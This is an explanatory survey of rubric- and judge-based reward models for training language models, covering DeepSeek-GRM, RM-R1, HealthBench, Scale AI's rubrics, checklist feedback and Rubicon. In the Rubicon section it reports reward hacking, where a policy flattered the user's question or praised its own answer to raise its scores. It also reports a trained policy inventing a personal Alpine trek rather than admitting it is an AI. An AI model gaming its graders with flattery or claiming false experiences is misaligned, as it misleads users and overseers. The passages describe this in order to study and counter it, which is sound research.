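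DeepSeek-GRM's instructions contain four general standards: following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance. The judge then does three things in one continuous piece of text:

1. It writes principles specific to the prompt, each with a percentage weight.
2. It critiques every answer using those principles.
3. It gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10 in a marked box, and a program extracts the numbers.

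One user asked for a behavioral neuroscience exam review that explained the material through analogies or metaphors. The judge gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the core material, 20% to clarity and 20% to how engaging the answer was. It rated both answers as comprehensive but the second answer's analogies as more creative, and scored the answers 8 and 9, which matched the label. A scalar model trained on compatible data scored the first answer higher.

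The weighted principles amount to a rubric that the judge writes on the spot. The judge goes from its critique to an overall score without a formula for applying the weights, which is implicit aggregation. Liu and colleagues examined a sample of wrong verdicts and found that most of the principles were sound, but the weights sometimes led to a wrong score. Errors in the critiques were more common, because the judge was poor at tasks such as counting and pattern matching and lacked expert knowledge. In one conversation, a user complained that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices were wrong. The judge made accurate real-time prices its most important criterion, then credited one answer with meeting it, although the judge could not look up prices.

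Before training the judge, the researchers tested whether principles help. On Chat Hard, a set of difficult comparisons between chat answers, an untrained Gemma model was right 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with a filtered set of only those principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. The filter used the correct verdicts for the same test questions, which a working judge wouldn't have, so the filtered results show how much good principles could add. The researchers decided to train the judge to write better principles.

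### Training the judge to write principles

The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the format. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgments for each item in a collection of labeled answers. The researchers discarded every judgment that reached the wrong verdict, and dropped items on which all three were right because those were too easy. For some items, they also told the model which answer was best and kept its judgment if the scores agreed. Mahan and colleagues had found that a judge generalized poorly when trained on justifications written by a model that had been given the verdict. Here the hinted judgments helped slightly, raising the average benchmark score at this stage from 68.0 to 68.8, but some skipped over the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The final training data contained 186,000 judgments and over a million examples of ordinary instruction following.

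The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the judge takes the place of the policy. For each prompt and its answers, the judge writes four separate judgments. If $S_i$ is the score that a judgment gives to answer $i$, and $j$ is the answer with the best label, the reward for the judgment is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every other answer } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

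A tie for first place therefore counts as a failure. When there is only one answer, the judge must give it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. If three of the four judgments are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.

DeepSeek had relied on the same kind of reward for mathematics, and here it is applied to the judge. Although a program can't check whether an essay is good, it can check whether the judge gave its highest score to the essay that people preferred. The principles aren't rewarded separately. Training reinforces them when the judgment they belong to ends in the right ranking, so it also reinforces a poor principle that happened to accompany a correct guess. Mistakes in the labels also carry over into the reward, and the researchers had to relabel part of one public dataset because its quality was too low.

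Training used no separate reward for correct formatting and relied on a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty was too weak, the judge's performance collapsed on a few kinds of test question. The two training stages took about 35 hours on 128 A100 chips.

Reinforcement learning accounted for a good part of the improvement. A version that skipped the written judgments and went straight to reinforcement learning improved from 66.1 to 68.7 on average. Mathematics data also helped the judge outside mathematics. Removing that data lowered accuracy on Chat Hard from 78.3% to 70.4%.

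### Voting, and a second model to filter the votes

To use more computing, DeepSeek-GRM judges the same answers $k$ times, in shuffled order, and a program adds up the scores:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{m=1}^{k} S_{i,m}$$

Here $S_{i,m}$ is the score of answer $i$ in judgment $m$. Each judgment has its own principles, so the total reflects several views of what matters. Ties also become rarer, because one judgment allows only ten scores, while the total of 32 judgments can range from 32 to 320.

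Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two JavaScript functions that compute a number sequence. The first function adds an unwanted term in one of its formulas, and the second is correct. In one judgment, the reward model claimed that both contained an error and scored both 8. In two others, it found the real mistake and scored the functions 5 and 9, then 7 and 10. The totals are 20 and 27, so the correct function wins despite the bad judgment.

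A bad judgment still adds noise, so the researchers trained a meta reward model to filter out bad judgments. This scalar model reads the prompt, the answers and a finished judgment, and estimates whether the verdict is right. With 32 judgments, the system keeps the 16 that the meta reward model rates highest and adds up the scores they gave the answers. In the JavaScript example, the meta reward model gave the mistaken judgment −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. The system still relies on a score that comes without an explanation, but only to choose among written judgments.

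The researchers tested the judge on four sets of comparisons. RewardBench and RMB cover a range of tasks, including safety. The other two are parts of the PPE benchmark, one recording people's preferences and the other covering tasks with checkable answers. The scalar model in the table is a Bradley-Terry model that they trained from the same Gemma model on compatible data. All figures are percentages.

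| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o, untrained as a judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

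The reported gain from voting depends on the starting point. Liu and colleagues report a gain of 3.1 points over a single judgment generated with some randomness in the wording, which averaged 67.9%. Without that randomness, a single judgment scores 69.9%, so voting over 32 judgments improves on that by only 1.1 points. The meta reward model adds another 1.8 points and is the main reason the judge passes GPT-4o. Principles matter more than the extra votes, because removing them lowers the single-judgment average from 69.9% to 67.5%.

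The researchers also compared sampling more judgments with using a larger model. With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version, which scored 88.4%. But the larger version had no reinforcement learning and was trained on only 50,000 judgments, so its score is weak evidence of how well a fully trained judge of that size could do.

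On checkable tasks, the scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM by about seven points, and even filtered voting didn't close the gap. Giving the judge the correct answer as a reference closed it, raising the judge's accuracy from 59.8% to 91.6%. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same pattern when GPT-4 graded mathematics. The judge's main weakness on these tasks was that it lacked the correct answer, which more principles and more votes cannot supply.

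DeepSeek-GRM's principles also helped other models. When GPT-4o judged with them, its accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 76.1% to 78.1%, slightly above what it achieved with the filtered set. The researchers suggested that a system could write and store principles in advance and leave the grading to another model or a program, which would make the judge a rubric generator.

None of these experiments used DeepSeek-GRM's scores to train a policy. Liu and colleagues left that to future work and cited the judge's slowness as an obstacle. Voting adds more to the computation than to the wait, because several judgments can run in parallel. DeepSeek later used a generative judge in training its V4 model.

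### RM-R1 and the value of writing the rubric first

In May 2025, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar judge, trained at the University of Illinois and other universities. Before comparing two answers, the judge classifies the prompt as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself before evaluating the answers. For a chat task, it writes a weighted rubric and justifies the weights before comparing the answers. The judge first trained on about 8,700 examples of reasoning written by stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one.

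The best version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model and 77.7% for GPT-4o. In an experiment on RewardBench that added the parts of the method one at a time, the starting model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%. Telling the judge to write a rubric or solve the problem first raised it to 90.1%, sorting prompts by type raised it to 90.8%, and the borrowed reasoning examples raised it to 91.4%. The rubric instruction thus added 0.6 points, much less than the 3.7 from training on labeled verdicts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes both judges as part of a trend toward stating criteria before judging. Doing so helped, but only modestly when the judge had to invent the criteria.

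An example from Chen and colleagues suggests why. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge wrote a rubric with 40% for accuracy, 30% for comprehensiveness, 20% for clarity and 10% for helpfulness. These priorities are sensible but would suit almost any medical question. The "accuracy" criterion doesn't list the symptoms, so the grade depends on the judge's own medical knowledge. The judge marked down one answer partly for including vision loss, which it treated as untypical, although damage to the retina is a known complication of the disease. A hematologist writing the rubric could have specified that vision loss was an acceptable answer.

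### HealthBench

Physicians wrote rubrics of that kind for HealthBench, a benchmark that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released the same month. Earlier medical benchmarks mostly resembled exams, and models had become very good at them. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that evaluation had to move beyond such tests and that grading answers with physician-written criteria was a very good method (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

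OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries on HealthBench, according to BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations in several languages, some with patients and others with health professionals, and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet, reports that the conversations came from synthetic generation and from people deliberately testing models' weak points. A model must reply as well as it can to the user's last message. Each conversation has its own criteria, such as facts to include and jargon to avoid, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

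Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, depending on how important the physicians considered it. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, print two. An answer earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In the large part of HealthBench that they used, about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. If $p_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is again the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, the score is

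$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, g_k}{\sum_{p_k>0} p_k}$$

The denominator is the most points an answer could earn. An answer that meets only negative criteria scores below zero. *DR Tulu* later trained with essentially the same formula.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' on the same answers, and Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. They used macro-F1, which measures agreement separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two, so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, compared with 0.681 among the physicians themselves.

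By this measure, replacing a physician with GPT-4.1 makes the grading no less consistent. But both figures are well below 1, which would mean perfect agreement. Physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, even with the criterion written down. The comparison also covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, and leaves out the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

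Those specific criteria may be easier to apply consistently. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), researchers scored repeated consultations with both case-specific rubrics and broad ratings of clinical skill. Rankings by total rubric score were nearly the same across repetitions, with a rank correlation of 0.915, while the broad ratings varied more. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with up to 30 criteria per answer, reports an average macro-F1 of 0.826 between its judge and two groups of physicians, over 82,500 verdicts. The judge, language and criteria all differ from HealthBench's, so the higher figure can't be attributed to specific criteria alone.

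### Why the benchmark was nearly a reward function

Physicians write a HealthBench rubric for each prompt, and a judge can then use it to score any number of answers to that prompt without collecting more human labels or training a reward model. A preference label compares only two particular answers, so a developer using preference labels has to train a reward model before scoring new ones.

Agnoli and colleagues' study shows how little else is needed. To assess AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, they submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries on 41,180 criteria. They had neither the clinical training nor the time to do the grading themselves. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. To use this procedure for training, a developer would replace Google's summaries with the policy's answers and pass the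 scores to GRPO.

Rubric scores also suit that purpose because they can distinguish between imperfect answers. When a verifiable reward marks every answer in a group wrong, the policy learns nothing from that group. With ten or so weighted criteria, two imperfect answers will often get different scores, and GRPO can reinforce the better one. The rubric also applies the same standard to every answer in the group, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles each time it judges. The criteria contain some of the medical knowledge that a judge may lack. If the rubric assigns −8 points to recommending a doubled warfarin dose, GPT-4.1 doesn't need to work out the danger itself.

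Training would still require more grading and more rubrics than testing. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each. With HealthBench's average of nearly ten criteria per conversation, grading those answers would take about 5,000 verdicts per step. DeepSeek also had well over 100,000 prompts, compared with HealthBench's 5,000, and any HealthBench conversation used in training is no longer a fair test. Physicians would have to write the additional rubrics unless a language model could do it.

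The evidence on agreement also comes only from answers by models that had not been trained against this grader, so it doesn't show whether the grader would stay accurate during training. DeepSeek's helpfulness model had also learned from reasonable labels, but its scores stopped tracking quality after a policy had trained on them for long enough. Within months, researchers were training policies on HealthBench-style rubrics and could begin to see whether scores based on written criteria would track quality for longer.

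## Summer 2025: rubrics become training rewards

HealthBench's physicians had written rubrics for 5,000 conversations, but reinforcement learning needed far more. In a paper posted on 23 July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, addressed this shortage by having a language model write a rubric for each question, using a good existing answer as a guide. Within a month, two other groups had trained policies on written criteria, one for following detailed instructions and one for creative writing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had also described using rubrics to train its Kimi K2 model.

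### Turning reference answers into rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions from public datasets, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The researchers asked the models for 7 to 20 criteria per question and got an average of 7.5. Each criterion had to be clear enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. Each was also labeled Essential, Important, Optional, or Pitfall, which marks a common mistake.

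One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer gives 780 units as the full correction, but recommends about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric's two Essential criteria are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 units. Three Important criteria cover the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation and the use of the patient's data. The rubric also has one Optional criterion and one Pitfall, which is failing to mention the risk of correcting too fast.

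The judge only has to check whether the answer recommends about 150 units, but the rubric can be no better than the question and reference answer behind it. One science question is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word doesn't exist, and the writer probably meant "emulsifiers". The one-sentence reference answer doesn't mention it, but the rubric still has an Important criterion for explaining how immulcifiers work. A policy that questioned the word could score lower than one that confidently explained it.

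### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The researchers tried both explicit and implicit aggregation. Their explicit formula divided the combined weight of the criteria an answer met by the combined weight of all the criteria. In the final version, an Essential criterion weighs 1.0, an Important one 0.7, an Optional one 0.3 and a Pitfall 0.9. An answer earns the Pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake.

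The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, then recommends all 780 units and meets no other criterion. It earns 1.7 of the 5.3, or 32%. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, an answer that lacked an Essential point was invalid, but the scoring formula only gives Essential criteria a larger weight.

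For implicit aggregation, the judge gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescaled to between 0 and 1. This judge can let one serious error, such as a wrong dose, determine the rating. Its output is very short because its instructions call for a rating with no explanation, but a developer who sees a 4 can't tell which criteria the answer missed.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It went through 300 steps of GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The researchers then tested it on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions with four options each. The conference version, published in 2026, revised the scores of the first. Online notes on that version list the results that Gunjal and colleagues obtained, in percentages:

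| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B as released) | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's assistant version) | 22.7 | 35.0 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Judge's rating, with the reference answer | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Four generic criteria, explicit | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Rubric for each prompt, explicit | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Rubric for each prompt, implicit | 31.2 | 37.6 |

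In their conference abstract, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that rates answers directly, but the gains calculated from the scores in the table are 22% and 8%.

HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a policy trained on rubrics may have an advantage there that has little to do with medicine. GPQA-Diamond is a useful check because it has fixed answers, but its scores are noisy. In the first version of the work, accuracy over four repeated evaluations had a standard deviation of up to five points, so the 2.8-point lead over the plain judge is only weak evidence.

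Implicit aggregation scored higher, and Scale AI concluded that a capable judge's overall assessment works better than a fixed formula. But the lead was only 1.5 points on HealthBench, and the company's default weights were simple, so a better formula might close it.

### How much the reference answer contributed

A judge given the reference answer but no rubric came close to the best result. On HealthBench, rubrics with implicit aggregation beat the plain judge by 5.7 points, and the reference answer alone accounts for 3.4 of those. Wolfe calls the remaining 2.3 points marginal. Rewriting a reference answer as a list of criteria helps, but much of the benefit comes from information already in the reference.

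The gap was wider when the researchers trained on HealthBench's own conversations and held back 1,000 for testing. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics from several sources, all with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench, held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
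| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on the reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics that o3-mini wrote from good reference answers. This result mattered for cost because clinicians' rubrics are scarce and their time is expensive, which *ClinAlign* (2026) gives as the reasons for the lack of a scalable way to learn from their expertise. The o3-mini rubrics still drew on medical expertise through the reference answers.

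The researchers stressed that rubrics written without a reference answer fell short. But these rubrics still gained eight points over the plain judge, which is the relevant comparison for a developer who has no reference answers. The model writing the rubrics didn't need to be strong either. In a related comparison, policies trained on reference-free rubrics scored 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and 31.9% when a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did.

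Importance labels made no clear difference. The policy scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with the full rubrics. Removing the Pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, while keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Small differences here mean little, since the team reports 35.9% and 37.2% for o3-mini's reference-based rubrics in two similar experiments. The researchers suspect that models are poor at predicting the mistakes a policy will make, which would explain why the Pitfall criteria contributed so little.

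### Generic criteria and small judges

The generic rubric had four criteria: the answer is accurate, covers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. The policy trained on them scored 12.5% on HealthBench, less than half the score of a policy whose judge had no rubric. One likely reason is that four equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts allow only five possible rewards, so many of the 16 answers in a group tie. A rating from 1 to 10 separates more of them. The accuracy criterion also makes the judge rely on its own medical knowledge, as RM-R1's sickle-cell rubric does.

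The exact size of this failure is uncertain. In the first version of the work, which used a 1,000-conversation subset of HealthBench, the generic rubric scored 24.7%, about the same as the plain judge. In both versions, criteria written for each prompt improved on a plain rating, but generic criteria did not.

Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy on medical questions with four different judges, each with and without rubrics, and tested the results on HealthBench:

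| Judge | Rating without a rubric | Rating with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

The policy trained using the smallest judge with rubrics was better than the one trained using GPT-4o-mini without them. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing from rubrics, so the benefit doesn't shrink steadily as judges get larger.

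Results were more consistent in a test on fixed pairs of answers. The researchers took 3,027 ideal answers from HealthBench and had OpenAI's o3 make each one subtly worse, for instance by removing a safety warning. Judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters all rated the better answer higher more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest improved most. This test probably favors rubrics based on reference answers, because the reference was presumably the same ideal answer the judge was supposed to prefer. Rubrics written without a reference also helped, but less.

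### Checklists from users' own requests

Most requests to an assistant come without a reference answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, which turns each request into yes-or-no questions about the answer. The researchers wanted checklists so complete that an answer would be acceptable if and only if every question got a "yes".

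A language model asked directly to list what a request calls for tends to repeat the request, so Viswanathan and colleagues based their checklists on the ways answers could fail. They first had four small Qwen models answer each request, which produced answers of varying quality. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters then identified ways such answers could fail, turned each into a question, and rated its importance from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 requests, they preferred the failure-based ones in 56% of cases and the direct ones in 38%. They built failure-based checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat.

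The 72-billion-parameter model was also the judge. It scored an answer 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce noise. Language models are bad at questions such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, the model also wrote a short program that returned 0 or 100, and the researchers averaged that result with the judge's score.

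A request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish shows why the checklist mattered. One answer was a correct translation and the other was a garble of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both 100. With questions about whether the answer was in Spanish and accurate, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0. The program also gave both answers 100, so the programs made mistakes too.

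The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on any single checklist question, labeled the answer with the higher weighted score as better, and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. They used the checklists to label a fixed set of answers, while Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to score new answers throughout training.

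The researchers tested the policy on five benchmarks. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow simple instructions, and InFoBench and FollowBench test more varied requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4's in general conversation. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models that others had trained on preferences. All figures are percentages.

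| Source of the preference labels | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

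Only labels from checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks, although the gain on strict IFEval was negligible. The average of IFEval's strict and looser measures rose by 1.3 points. The same judge without a checklist made the policy worse on all five, so having a large model grade a small one does not by itself explain the improvement.

The paper's title overstates these results. Training with Skywork gave slightly better results on Arena-Hard and much better results on AlpacaEval, which both measure which answer a judge prefers. Training with checklists worked better when the user had set specific requirements. Skywork was also better at identifying the preferred answer in RewardBench's fixed pairs, with 89.9% accuracy on Chat Hard compared with 80.7% for checklist scores. Accuracy on fixed pairs again did not predict which judge would train a policy to follow instructions better.

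The method of obtaining the checklists also affected the results. With direct checklists, the policy scored 69.5% on strict IFEval, lower than before training, and 72.8% on FollowBench, though its InFoBench score was unaffected.

Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, while training the policy took about three. Cutting the number of scores per question from 25 to five reduced grading time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

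In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every checklist item. The researchers responded by adding to every checklist a maximum-importance requirement that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

### Rubicon and the conflict between strict and creative tasks

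In August, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to creative writing and emotional support, where an answer may have no facts to match and no explicit requirements to meet. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University in China, named its method Rubicon and built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics, each written by people, language models or both.

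Rubicon's rubrics range from short programs that check, for example, whether a passage contains the word "education" to criteria that leave much to the judge. One rubric for a "plain narrative" style scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5, and rewards simple sentences, restrained emotion and concrete detail. The researchers usually wrote a rubric first and then found or generated prompts to suit it. They also filtered out prompts on which the starting model scored very high or very low. Adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, so they tested each set before using it.

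Training on about 5,000 examples raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B on seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5. Qwen3-30B-A3B is an open model with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 20 times larger, averaged 68.1. Scores rose by 4.1 and 4.5 points on two writing benchmarks and by 6.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain would be 3.9 points instead of 5.2.

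Huang and colleagues say the model kept its general abilities. This is roughly true of its average scores, but it lost 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and gained 4.2 on AIME 2024.

Training on strict and creative tasks together often lowered overall performance, which the researchers call the seesaw effect. Their separate runs suggest that the two kinds of rubric reinforce different habits. For example, a story that experiments with form can easily break a rule about length or required words. A policy trained only on creativity and empathy lost about six points on each of two tests of strict instruction following, and one trained only on instruction following lost 2.2 points on emotional intelligence.

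Their remedy was to train in stages, first on strict instructions and then on open-ended tasks. They present it as a practical fix, not a full solution. The final policy still scored 1.9 points lower on IFEval than the starting model.

A rubric can also omit something that matters. One prompt in the demonstration of the plain style is "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replies that it doesn't have personal experiences and offers to help the user reflect. The trained policy invents a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, including the line "My body was a symphony of ache". Huang and colleagues present this as a more human style. The style rubric rewards authenticity of voice but has no criterion for honesty about being an AI. The prose isn't particularly plain either, which suggests that the judge scored leniently on the criteria the rubric did contain.

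### A rubric written to catch reward hacking

The early Rubicon runs, which covered only a few abilities, soon produced reward hacking. The researchers examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and found two recurring tricks. The model either opened by praising the user's question or included praise for its own answer, such as a note that the response was well structured and comprehensive. Both tricks are easy to produce, and a judge scoring warmth or completeness can reward them as if they were signs of quality.

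The team wrote a separate rubric for these tricks and used it in all the later stages. The judge checks whether the first sentence compliments the question and whether any passage compliments the answer. It has examples of what not to flag, such as calling artificial intelligence an interesting field, which isn't praise of the question. An answer with either kind of praise gets a reward of zero, whatever its other merits.

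According to Huang and colleagues, this ended the sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, though they give no figures for the effect. The rubric covers only tricks that people have already noticed, so someone has to spot and add any new ones the policy finds.

### Veto, saturation and interaction

The zero reward is an example of a veto. In the fever example, answer B gave sound advice but also recommended aspirin, and the weighted sum still gave it a positive advantage. Suppose a developer makes aspirin a veto, so that any answer recommending it scores zero:

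| Answer | Weighted sum | Advantage | With veto | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23/30 | 0.28 | 23/30 | 0.65 |
| B (recommends aspirin) | 22/30 | 0.16 | 0 | −1.29 |
| C | 8/30 | −1.60 | 8/30 | −0.61 |
| D | 30/30 | 1.16 | 30/30 | 1.24 |

Training now makes B less probable. In any group, a vetoed answer can't score above the average, because it scores zero and this formula allows no lower score. HealthBench's formula allows negative scores, so a vetoed answer there would need the lowest possible score instead of zero.

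A veto has drawbacks. Training now discourages C, which gives the parent no useful advice, much less than before. Also, if every answer in a group recommends aspirin, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if some answers were otherwise much better.

A veto also lets a single verdict decide the whole score. Suppose D warns the parent not to give aspirin, and the judge mistakes the warning for a recommendation. Under the weighted sum, D would drop to 22/30 and keep a positive advantage of 0.52. The veto would cut its score to zero and its advantage to −0.83, leaving the unhelpful C slightly above average. Vetoes are therefore safest on criteria that the judge rarely gets wrong, and opening praise is easier to recognize than bad medical advice.

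Huang and colleagues list three other departures from the weighted sum but give no formulas, so the examples here are only illustrations. One of them, saturation, makes each additional point on a quality worth less. A story that scores 10 for imagery and 2 for plot has the same total as one that scores 6 for both. If the reward adds the square roots of the scores instead, the uneven story gets 4.58 and the balanced one 4.90. A policy then gains less from perfecting the quality that is easiest to improve.

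An interaction rule adds or subtracts points for a combination of criteria. In the fever rubric, a developer might give a bonus to answers that name the warning signs and explain when to see a doctor, because a parent needs both pieces of information to know when to act. But ten criteria have 45 possible pairs, so nobody is likely to set more than a few of these bonuses by hand.

The last rule, reward shaping, increases the differences between high scores, because good answers often get nearly the same score. GRPO cancels any uniform rescaling, so the increase has to be uneven. For example, the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 could be widened more than the gap between 0.40 and 0.45.

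Huang and colleagues didn't publish a comparison of these rules with a plain weighted sum, so it's unclear how much any of the rules contributed to Rubicon's gains.

Later work has looked for weights that don't depend on a developer's guesses. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a sum of fixed points can give very different answers the same reward. Under the fever rubric, for example, an answer that only advises fluids scores 15/30, and so does one that names the warning signs and says when to see a doctor but also recommends aspirin.

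Yazdani and colleagues borrow a statistical model from educational testing, where each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. A network predicts both values for each criterion from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is an estimate of the answer's quality based on the verdicts on all the criteria together. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That assumption fits a rubric of medical facts better than one that mixes strict formatting with creativity, two goals that conflicted in the Rubicon experiments.

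Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that if all 16 answers in a group meet a criterion, or none do, it adds the same amount to every reward and GRPO cancels it out, however important the criterion is. Their method, POW3R, therefore shifts weight during training toward criteria the policy can currently learn from, but keeps the human-chosen weights for measuring the policy.

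## Autumn 2025 to 2026: producing rubrics in bulk and training models on them

By autumn 2025, the main obstacle to training on rubrics was a shortage of good ones. Physicians had little time to write them, and the best model-written rubrics from that summer relied on a reference answer for every question. Over the next year, researchers tried other sources of criteria, including existing preference labels, strong models' answers, web searches and the mistakes of the model being trained.

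### OpenRubrics: turning preference labels into criteria

Public datasets already held many preference pairs, but not the reasons for the preferences. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues at Purdue, Emory and other universities released OpenRubrics, a dataset in which a language model guessed those reasons and wrote them as criteria. The prompts cover general conversation, instruction following, science and medicine. For the science and medical questions, open models wrote several answers and two scalar reward models picked the best and worst, so those rubrics are based on the reward models' preferences rather than those of human experts.

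GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote the rubrics. It typically saw the prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and followed three steps:

1. List every explicit requirement in the prompt, such as a length limit. These become "hard rules".
2. Note the specific ways in which the better answer beats the worse one.
3. Turn each difference into a "principle" that could apply to any topic.

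In the instructions' example, the model may note in the second step that the better answer correctly called Zeus a myth, but the finished principle can't mention Zeus or any other name, fact or number from the answers. This keeps a rubric from rewarding answers just for resembling one example. It also makes these rubrics much less specific than HealthBench's. A principle could ask for accurate advice on dosage, but not for "about 150 units" of bicarbonate, so the judge would have to know the right dose.

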